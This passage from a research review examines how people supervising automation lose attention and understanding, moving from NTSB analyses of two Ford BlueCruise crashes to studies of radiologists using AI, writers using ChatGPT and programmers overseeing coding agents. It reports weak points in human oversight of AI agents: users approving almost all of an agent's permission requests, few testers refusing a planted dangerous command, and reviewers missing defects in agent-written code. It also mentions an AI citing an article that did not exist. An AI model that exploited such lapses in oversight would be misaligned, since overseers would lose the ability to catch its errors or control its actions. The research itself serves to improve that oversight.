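The two Ford Mustang Mach-Es crashed eight days apart. Each was travelling at more than 70 mph at night when it hit a vehicle stopped in a highway lane. Neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered to avoid the collisions. The first crash, in San Antonio, killed the driver of the stopped vehicle, a Honda. The second, in Philadelphia, killed two people.

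The San Antonio driver could have seen the Honda from about 1,300 feet away, which gave him roughly 12 seconds at his speed. The road was straight and lit. Another driver, who was controlling her own speed, had already changed lanes to avoid the Honda. The eye-tracking camera in the Ford recorded six glances in the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
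| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The car had also alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Yet the monitoring system classified him as attentive in the final five seconds, because it restarted its five-second timer whenever it detected him looking forward for even a fifth of a second. He had looked back at the road three times, but probably never long enough to recognise the hazard.

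The driver told police that he had been following directions to a charging station and had seen "a black thing, and that's about all". His loss of attention is well documented. The NTSB also concluded that he relied too much on the automation, based on his pattern of glances, the earlier alerts and evidence that he understood the system. He had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles.

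But familiarity with a system doesn't prove that someone knows its limits. Ford designed the car's cruise control so that above 65 mph it would not slow for vehicles its sensors had never detected moving. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this. The driver could have known that he was responsible for watching the road and still have wrongly expected the car to slow for the Honda. The NTSB never interviewed him, so what he expected is unknown. People also look at navigation screens when driving by hand, and the investigation had no recording of his usual glances for comparison.

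In Philadelphia, the camera system recorded the driver as looking through the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact. It classified her as attentive with high confidence. But an image taken two seconds before impact showed her holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators seated another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded him as looking through the windshield.

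Her gaze data are therefore much weaker evidence than they first appear. The car alerted her to look at the road 26 seconds before the crash and recorded her eyes as back on it within three seconds. But she may only have raised a phone into the same line of sight. Investigators could not examine her phone, and her call records showed no call or text in progress. Phone use is a likely explanation for her failure to respond, but the image doesn't prove it.

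Alcohol and speed make this crash still harder to interpret. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She was also travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Given the road layout, a driver had about five seconds to see the stationary car at 71 mph, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. Another car had swerved out of the way shortly before and may have blocked her view for part of that time. Alcohol and speeding would have endangered people even without BlueCruise, so the case for overreliance is weaker here than in San Antonio.

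### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators start from a crash, so they seldom study drivers who noticed a problem in time. In Nordhoff and De Winter's interviews, drivers described stepping in before the automation could fail, and most such takeovers leave no accident report. The interviews are also biased, because the researchers recruited through Tesla forums and social media, and 91 per cent of the drivers were men. Still, they show that drivers take over successfully in ordinary use.

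Crash reports alone cannot show how much a behaviour increases the risk of a crash, because they include no comparison group of journeys that ended safely. Suppose that investigators found a distracted driver in 90 per cent of crashes involving automation. If drivers were also distracted in 90 per cent of similar journeys that ended safely, distraction would not have raised the risk. If they were distracted in only 10 per cent of those safe journeys, it would have raised the odds of a crash 81-fold.

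Even the list of crashes is incomplete. US rules require manufacturers to report certain crashes that happen within 30 seconds of someone using partial automation, but manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 per cent of the total, and Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars sent the company information about most of its reported crashes, whereas Ford had not designed its data collection for this purpose. The difference between the two totals is therefore weak evidence of which company's drivers are more attentive.

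Evidence about understanding is especially scarce. Investigators may have gaze data, phone records and the position of the controls, but they rarely have a statement of what the operator expected at the time. The NTSB says that in some earlier investigations it inferred disengagement from drivers' failure to respond to obvious hazards. This is risky if investigators then use disengagement to explain the failure to respond. The drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track also failed to respond, though nearly all had their eyes on the road.

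Causes that leave a trace are also easier to identify after an accident. The NTSB distinguishes unintentional disengagement, such as mind wandering, from deliberate misuse, such as texting or watching videos. A camera can record a driver holding a phone, but not what the driver is thinking about. None of the four cases provides direct evidence of mind wandering, so they can't confirm the link proposed in the 2017 review, though mind wandering may still play a part in accidents.

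### How much does automation prevent?

The NTSB cites several studies in which forward collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, which intervene only when a crash is near, reduced crashes or made them less severe. Neither system prevented the BlueCruise crashes. Automatic braking did not engage in either car, and the car in Philadelphia sent the signal for a warning only in the last fifth of a second before the crash. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond reliably to a stationary vehicle when the car is approaching at highway speed in the dark.

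A new US standard requires automatic braking on new light vehicles, most of which must comply by September 2029. The system must prevent collisions with vehicles ahead, including stationary ones, at speeds up to 62 mph, and must at least activate at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB estimated that if such a system had braked hard 146 feet from the Honda in San Antonio, it would have reduced the impact speed from 74 to about 39 mph. In the crash data the NTSB used, that reduction lowers the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

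The evidence for systems that take over routine steering and speed control is much less favourable. In 2024, Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Nissans and BMWs that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance systems. After adjusting for differences such as headlight quality, the institute found no lower crash rate in the cars with partial automation. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may perform differently. The result also doesn't show that partial automation has no effect, since it might prevent some crashes and cause others.

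Large mileage figures don't settle the question. Dnistran reported in December 2026, in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, that drivers had covered that distance in five years. Three of the 35 incidents Ford had reported by the end of 2025 were fatal. The low death rate this seems to imply is uncertain, because the incident list is probably incomplete and also covers driving with hands on the wheel, while the billion miles all come from highways suited to hands-free driving. Drivers also choose when to use such systems. Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees switched theirs off in bad weather and on unusual roads, which would leave the more difficult miles to manual driving.

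The difference between emergency braking and partial automation fits what the earlier experiments found about control. With emergency braking, the driver steers, watches the results and corrects mistakes until the last moment. Partial automation does much of this throughout the journey but still depends on the driver to notice when it fails. A car can have both systems, so the safety benefit of one is not evidence that the other is safe.

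## Do the same effects appear in people who supervise AI systems?

A radiologist checking an AI program's marks on a mammogram is supervising a machine, and so is a programmer overseeing a *coding agent*, which is software that uses a language model to write, edit and run code with little step-by-step direction. But both have more time than a pilot or driver. The drivers on the Swedish test track had about three seconds to respond to the object in their lane. The programmer can stop, reread the code and run it again, and a mistake in finished code usually does no harm until somebody uses it. It may not matter if a reviewer needs a few extra minutes to work out what is going on.

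On the other hand, mistakes in text or code can be harder to notice. When an aircraft descends by mistake, its altimeter shows the change and an alarm may sound, but a wrong line of code looks much like the lines around it and may pass every automatic test. So reviewers often have to think of a case the code might handle badly and try it themselves.

People who supervise AI systems may also have no continuous process to lose track of. Each mammogram is a separate case, so a radiologist whose attention lapses can start afresh with the next one, as the drone volunteers could with each new cluster of obstacles. Supervising a coding agent is closer to supervising a flight. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that top users let the agent work for more than forty minutes at a time. A user who checks on the agent after that long has to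 find out what it has changed.

### How closely do people check an agent's actions?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Anthropic had earlier reported 93 per cent. The drone volunteers acknowledged about the same share of the autopilot's turns, but their clicks had no effect on the flight, whereas a programmer can stop a command by refusing it.

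A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests. If only 3 commands in 100 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent. As with complacency, we need to know how often people should have refused.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 hired testers, who worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, so the right response was to refuse it. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) did. An automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, so most of them were recognisable as dangerous. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

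That drop looks like a vigilance decrement, or the decline in checking that follows a long run without failures, but it may also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly all along. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated checker, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The published results show only whether testers approved the command, not whether they failed to read it, read it without understanding it, or didn't care what happened in a test environment.

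Users seem more involved in larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39 per cent of the time. Experienced users approve fewer individual steps, but Digital Watch reports that they interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. They may have moved from "in" the loop to "on" it, in the terms used for drivers.

Some people stop monitoring an AI system for a while. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Some said they deliberately checked less when the stakes were low. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking, for example when an AI cited an article that did not exist. Readers show the same difference when they tune out knowingly or zone out without noticing.

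### Does the brain do less when ChatGPT helps to write?

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises a survey by Lee and colleagues in which office workers who often used AI reported less mental effort and described a shift from "doing" to "overseeing". In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues looked for signs of such a change in the brain by recording electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays over three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no tools.

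Kosmyna and colleagues measured *connectivity*, the statistical link between activity at different places on the scalp. It was weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them accurately. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. Their connectivity was reduced, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that they were still less engaged.

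In a comment on the study by Kosmyna and colleagues, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue that it was too small and that its statistics are hard to check. They calculate that a study of this kind would need about 159 people to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without fully explaining how they had guarded against chance findings. They also counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of such connections doesn't measure how active anyone's brain was overall. In one range of frequencies, the ChatGPT group had more of these connections than the group without tools.

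Even a well-established difference in connectivity would be hard to interpret. Composing sentences is different work from editing them, so ChatGPT users might show weaker connectivity even if they were following the essay closely. Their lower sense of ownership is also ambiguous because, as Stanković and colleagues point out, people who say that less of an essay is theirs may be right. Quoting a sentence tests memory for wording more than understanding. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked people about their arguments, which would have tested understanding better, but didn't report the results. The study therefore covers involvement and memory for wording, but not sensory attention or comprehension.

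A more recent experiment with programmers also found less ownership and poorer memory. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analysed results from 55 students who completed three short programming tasks with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search:

| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Share of the code students considered their own | 45% | 81% |
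| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |

The gap in recall barely changed over two days, which suggests that the ChatGPT users took in less to begin with rather than forgetting faster. The experiment measured feelings of ownership and recall in the same students, but the averages don't show whether those who felt least ownership also remembered least. Bergh and Vassar also recorded pupil size and heart rate, but lost too much of the data to draw firm conclusions about mental effort.

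### Where do clinicians look when AI marks the image?

Medical images are a good test of attention because researchers know where the disease is and can record whether a reader looks there. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI support. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

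With AI, the radiologists looked closely at less of the breast (9.5 per cent of its area instead of 11.1 per cent) and spent longer on the lesions (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). Their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that low scores from the AI probably reassured the radiologists, while high scores prompted a second look. Looking at less of the image is efficient if the AI marks the right places, but could be dangerous if there is a cancer elsewhere.

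In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested that danger with ten experienced readers from the British breast screening programme. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The number of places they looked at per second fell only from 0.47 to 0.44, a 6 per cent drop that seems too small to explain the lower detection rate. Readers may have seen suspicious areas and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them, but the overall rate doesn't show whether they looked at the cancers themselves.

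Readers also cleared more of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, 39 per cent with AI compared with 21 per cent without it. If they had simply been following the AI, they should have cleared fewer. They may have been less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round, which would explain both this result and the previous one. Since everyone used the AI second, the study can't separate its effect from a general change between rounds.

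The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found clearer signs that radiologists defer to AI. The 27 participants assigned mammograms to standard diagnostic categories after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 80 and 20 per cent for inexperienced ones. These results alone don't show whether the radiologists had stopped examining the image or had examined it and trusted the AI over their own judgement.

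AI marks don't always make readers search less of an image. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with simulated AI boxes around suspected nodules, and again without boxes at least two weeks later. When the boxes were correct, readers took about five seconds longer and looked over more of the lungs than they did without boxes. They may have been quicker without boxes only because they had seen the images before.

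The three radiologists also differed in how they responded to the AI's mistakes. Twelve of the X-rays had a nodule but no box. One radiologist found eight of these nodules without AI but only two with it, while the other two each found one or two more with AI. The radiologist who did worse with AI was also the fastest of the three and agreed with it on 95 per cent of the images. Three radiologists are too few to show how common this is, but the group average would have hidden it.

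Some doctors resist bad advice well. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 intensive-care doctors to examine simulated patients with sepsis and choose doses of two treatments before seeing an AI's recommendation. The doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The unsafe doses were extreme, so they were probably easier to recognise than a faint cancer. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but didn't look back more at the patient's chart or monitor. Their not looking back is weak evidence of complacency, because they had just examined the patient and chosen their own doses.

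The display affects how often people look back at the evidence. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, gave 56 clinically trained people AI advice on 24 chest X-rays. The advice was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half the participants could open a card stating which part of the image to check. When the AI was wrong, these participants looked back and forth between its answer and the image more often than those without the card. But looking longer doesn't prove that someone understands more, a caution also found in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of 23 studies. These imaging studies measured attention or the quality of decisions, but not how involved the readers felt.

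### Failing to learn and losing track

Research on how AI affects understanding has mostly tested whether people learn a skill, which is different from comprehension as defined here. Programmers who know a language thoroughly can still lose track of the system's state, such as which files an agent has just changed, but they can often catch up by reading. Beginners may watch every change and still be unable to tell whether the code is right, and rereading it may not help them. Taking over from an agent requires both skill and knowledge of the system's current state.

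In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 per cent difference, but it is about 15 per cent of the available points. On average, the AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

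Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
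| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The people in the last row spent the longest on the tasks and learned the least, so staying busy with the AI was not enough to ensure learning. People in all three high-scoring styles asked for explanations. This resembles Endsley and Kiris's conclusion that people understand less when they process information passively. However, the groups were tiny, and people chose their own style, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated or better programmers to begin with.

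Other experiments support the idea that how people use AI matters. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that access to AI during a learning session raised students' later test scores, and that a smaller gain remained after a week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares this result with Shen and Tamkin's and notes that the gains were mainly among students who used the AI to explain concepts. It also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help made people worse at working without it, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In all these studies, people again chose how to use the AI.

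None of this shows whether people lose track of what an AI system is doing. Shen and Tamkin recorded how people used the assistant, which partly measures involvement, but they did not measure sensory attention or awareness of the system's state. To test that awareness, researchers could adapt the freeze method by pausing an agent partway through a job, hiding the screen and asking the programmer what the agent had changed and what it would do next.

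### A study that came close to measuring all three

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a defect that the checks missed in the other two. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions. They recorded participants' eye movements, actions, and ratings of their own effort, thoroughness and confidence.

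Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Where the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
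| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants almost always did some extra checking, so failures from not checking at all were rare. In one task, the code was meant to subtract refunds from a bill but ignored them. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would have revealed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero. Thinking of that test required understanding what the code was supposed to do. Poor understanding could therefore keep people from looking for the right evidence, which would reverse the order in the serial account. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners 17 per cent, which fits this explanation, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

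The study also shows that activity can be a poor measure of involvement. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62 per cent of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it. Eye movements were less informative. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people looked at fewer places per minute when they fixed the defect than when they missed it. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other looked at more places per minute in the task where they fixed it.

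A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the real difference could easily be smaller.

Of these AI studies, this one came closest to measuring all three effects. Fixing a defect requires some comprehension, but the researchers didn't separately test what people understood about the code. They also had no comparison group working without AI, so the results can't show that handing over the coding caused the missed defects. They didn't ask participants what they were thinking about during the tasks, so the role of mind wandering is unknown.

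## Which remedies restore involvement, attention or understanding?

Testing a remedy can also help show how the effects on involvement, attention and understanding are connected. If operators understand poorly only because they miss signals, an alert should restore their understanding, but if the cause is leaving decisions to the machine, they will need to make decisions themselves. In practice these tests are less precise, because most remedies change several things at once and few researchers measure all three effects.

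### Handing tasks back

*Adaptive automation* adjusts how much the machine does according to the operator's state or the situation. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tested a version that gives air traffic controllers more to do when their brain activity suggests that their vigilance is falling. Fourteen professional Italian controllers supervised simulated traffic around Munich airport in two 45-minute sessions, each with about 100 aircraft and very few conflicts. In one session, the automation stayed at its highest level and solved problems itself. In the other, a computer checked the brain recordings every five minutes, lowering the level of automation if they had shown mostly low vigilance and raising it again once vigilance recovered.

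The remedy targeted both involvement and attention. At the lower level of automation, controllers had to accept incoming aircraft by hand and resolve conflicts themselves, over a larger area. The display also highlighted aircraft they had not looked at for a while and showed the controllers questions about the traffic.

With adaptive automation, the average vigilance score rose from 0.42 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 (low) to 1 (high). The share of the session that the computer classed as low vigilance fell from 60 to 39 per cent. Controllers also looked at newly arrived aircraft sooner, but this difference was only just significant (*p* = .045).

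The vigilance score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score also determined when tasks were handed back. The computer learned to calculate it from a 15-minute calibration session. It treated the first five minutes, when controllers had to answer two questions, as high vigilance and the last five, when they only watched, as low. Giving controllers more to do might therefore raise the score even if they became no better at noticing trouble. The earlier first looks are more independent evidence, although the highlighting may have helped with the aircraft that controllers were slowest to notice.

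Reported mind wandering and workload did not change significantly. Di Flumeri and colleagues couldn't compare performance because controllers had no tasks that could be scored at the highest level of automation. They used the questions about traffic to keep controllers engaged and did not report the answers as a measure of understanding. The experiment provides some evidence that returning tasks improves attention, but no evidence about understanding. The earlier experiment by Endsley and Kiris, in which people understood more when they kept part of the decision, is still better evidence that a larger role protects understanding.

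Di Flumeri and colleagues also had no session in which tasks returned to the operator at random times, a comparison they recommend for future work. Without it, we can't tell whether the brain recordings helped or whether any regular spell of manual work would have done as well. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, describes an earlier comparison in which heart-rate measurements triggered more changes in how tasks were divided between the operator and the automation than performance measurements did. The benefits differed between tasks, so more frequent changes were not necessarily better.

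There is more evidence of better performance from systems that manage how demanding the work is. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* reports that air traffic controllers performed better when a system used their brain signals to adjust how much assistance they received. However, relieving an overloaded controller is a different problem from re-engaging one who has too little to do.

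### Reminders to pay attention

Cars with partial automation usually infer attention from the driver's hands or eyes. *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023) sets out the international rules for assisted steering at the time. The car had to show a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, add a sound after another 15, and switch off the assistance after another 30. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 1.8 kilometres in the minute before the assistance switches off.

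Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied what such reminders teach people. They lent Teslas for a month to 14 drivers who had never used partial automation. Each driver received an hour and a half of training. The cars measured turning force on the steering wheel and showed a silent message if they didn't detect any. If the driver didn't respond, the car added sounds, and eventually it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

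| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles with Autopilot | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The reminders worked as judged by escalations and lockouts. But in the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers spent looking away from the road was 9 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after a reminder ended. They seem to have learned how long they could do something else before they had to respond. David Harkey, president of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), comments in its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that drivers taught that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few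 seconds" will do just that.

The reminders could distract drivers who were paying attention. In 52 per cent of the first-stage cases with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. During these reminders, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road dropped from 77 to 56 per cent, mostly because they looked at the display. It rose to 74 per cent afterwards.

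The study had no group without reminders, so drivers without them might have become less attentive even faster. Mueller and colleagues also analysed only the reminders and the ten seconds on either side. In a companion study of 29 Volvo drivers, the group with an updated reminder system still spent, while using the automation, more than 30 per cent of its time on other activities, such as eating or using a phone. The researchers had recruited that group differently, so they could not isolate the effect of the update.

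A gaze-tracking camera is harder to trick than a steering-wheel sensor, which responds to a nudge, but it still can't detect what the driver expects. Drivers' expectations were the problem on the Swedish test track, where reminders kept their eyes on the road but 28 per cent still crashed. Carsten and colleagues also doubt that current monitoring systems can reliably detect inattention.

### Looking up without taking over

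Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, tested a reminder that appears only where trouble is likely. In a driving simulator, 41 people played games on a tablet while the car drove itself. In one version, the car gave the message "Please monitor" 12 seconds before a pedestrian crossing. If pedestrians then stepped out, it gave the message "Please take over" five seconds before a collision would occur. The other version gave only the "Please take over" message.

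The early request restored attention. In 61 of 68 cases, drivers were looking at the road when the takeover request came, compared with 15 of 67 without the early request. They also responded faster and kept a larger safety margin. They rarely overreacted, braking at only 1 of 114 crossings without pedestrians.

In a final drive, the car prompted people to monitor but issued no takeover request when pedestrians appeared. People responded later than when they had received both messages, and some failed to respond. The researchers had told them that a takeover request would come if the car successfully detected a critical event, so they may have waited for it. As on the test track, prompting people to look did not fully replace telling them to act.

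Lu and colleagues did not question drivers about the situation, so we have to infer the drivers' expectations from their behaviour. The final drive also began with two requests to monitor at empty crossings, so drivers may have taken the third request less seriously, a response to false alarms known as the *cry-wolf effect*.

Drivers may monitor automation better with their hands on the wheel than with their eyes alone. Lu and colleagues cite a simulator study by Christian Gold's team in which drivers who kept their hands on the wheel while monitoring took over faster, and had fewer failures to intervene, than those who only watched. Having their hands closer to the controls might explain why they were faster, but it less obviously explains why they had fewer failures. Contact with the wheel may have kept them more involved, although the study did not establish this.

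### Explanations of what the machine is doing

If drivers misjudge what a car will do, one simple remedy is to show them when the automation is uncertain. In another experiment that Lu and colleagues cite, a symbol appeared when the situation was unclear, such as when the car ahead was driving between two lanes. Drivers received no takeover request, so they had to decide for themselves whether to act. When the automation failed, those who had the symbol intervened with more time to spare. The symbol may have corrected their expectations of the car, or it may just have made them look up.

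Avetisyan and colleagues tested fuller explanations with 340 people, who watched six short videos of rides in an automated car. One group received no explanations, and the others received one of three kinds, as text or as text with a voice. When a pedestrian crossed from behind a bus, the simplest explanation was "Running pedestrian detected". The second kind added that the pedestrian intended to cross, and the third also put the risk of hitting the pedestrian at 90 per cent.

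All three kinds of explanation clearly raised situation awareness scores. Which kind participants received, if any, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. Adding a voice also helped, but accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation.

The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in their effect on awareness. Avetisyan and colleagues combined the questions about perception, comprehension and projection into one score, so the result doesn't show whether comprehension improved. The explanations may also have given people some of the answers, in which case those questions tested reading more than understanding. If naming the pedestrian was enough for people to understand the scene, the result would support the serial account, in which restored perception restores understanding.

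People who received the second kind of explanation trusted the car most, but reported a higher workload than those who received the simplest kind or none. Participants watched short videos with nothing else to do, and nobody had to take over. A driver who has been looking at a phone may not have time to read an explanation.

The content of an explanation can matter more than the amount of information in it. Avetisyan and colleagues describe an experiment by Jeamin Koo's team in which a car braked suddenly for an obstacle. Drivers who were told only that the car was braking drove worse, because they tried to take back control without understanding why it had braked. Drivers who were told about both the braking and the obstacle drove most safely, but they also had the highest workload. The drivers must have felt the car brake even without an explanation, so a missed signal was not the problem.

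Other studies also suggest that one kind of information improves speed and another improves understanding. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* reports that telling drivers what action to take made them take over faster, while telling them more about the hazard improved their situation awareness. The study measured awareness through eye movements, so the second finding may show only that drivers looked in better places.

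Explanations are least dependable in a *silent failure*, when the automation fails without warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) distinguishes displays of what the car detects, which mainly support perception, from explanations of its decisions, which mainly support projection. If the car's sensors miss an obstacle, neither will include it. A driver who watches the road might notice that the obstacle is missing from the display and realise that the car won't brake, but one who relies on the display might be more confident than with no display at all. The paper describes the effect of such displays on takeovers during silent failures as underexplored.

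Explanations can also come after an interruption. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes two aids for people supervising several drones: a short replay of recent events and a timeline with bookmarks. Both are meant to show operators what changed while their attention was elsewhere, which a simple reminder to look back at the screen doesn't do.

### Training people to monitor

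Training could teach people when to look, how the automation fails or how to check what it is doing. Simply telling them about its limits looks least promising, and this did not prevent the crashes on the Swedish test track. The drivers in Mueller and colleagues' study had practised with Autopilot on the road but still became less attentive around the reminders over the month. Parasuraman and Manzey similarly concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

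Practice at controlling the process has better support. In Wickens and Kessel's larger experiment, it made people better at detecting failures when they later only watched, apparently because they had learned how the system behaved. If so, their understanding helped their attention, because knowing what to expect made it easier to notice when something was wrong.

It is less clear how to give the same benefit to people supervising a car or an airliner. They need to know how both the vehicle and its automation behave, and practice at steering mainly teaches them about the vehicle. Experiencing failures might teach them about the automation, but several of the test-track drivers who had seen the car drift out of its lane later failed to avoid the obstacle. A better test of monitoring training would teach one group to check at set intervals and another to predict the automation's next action,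 then compare what each group noticed and understood.

### Predicting situation awareness from the body

All these remedies would be easier to use well if a machine could detect when an operator needed them. The review *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* identifies eye tracking as one of the best-validated signals of perception and comprehension, but reports that most of the reliable results come from simulators and training and that field use remains unsettled.

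*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) reports one of the most thorough attempts so far. Sensors recorded 31 people's brain activity, blood oxygen in the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance while they performed simulated flight tasks. The simulation froze 12 times at unpredictable moments, about every two minutes. Each time, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of situation awareness. They might have to say whether a fuel pump was on (perception), whether the level in a tank was rising or falling (comprehension), or whether the tank would soon be too low (projection).

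The researchers then tested how well the signals predicted scores they had not used to build their models. They report this as *Q²*, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means the model did no better than guessing the average every time.

| Model | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model selecting from all the signals | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Separate predictions from six sensors, combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
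| Brain activity and eye movements only, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The signals carried real information, since none of the 50 models that Smith and colleagues built in the same way from shuffled scores did as well. But the single model couldn't predict comprehension at all, and combining the sensors left most of the variation in comprehension unexplained. Remedies for lost comprehension have the least direct evidence, so a dependable way to detect the loss would be especially useful. Smith and colleagues say that the predictions may not yet be good enough for real-time use.

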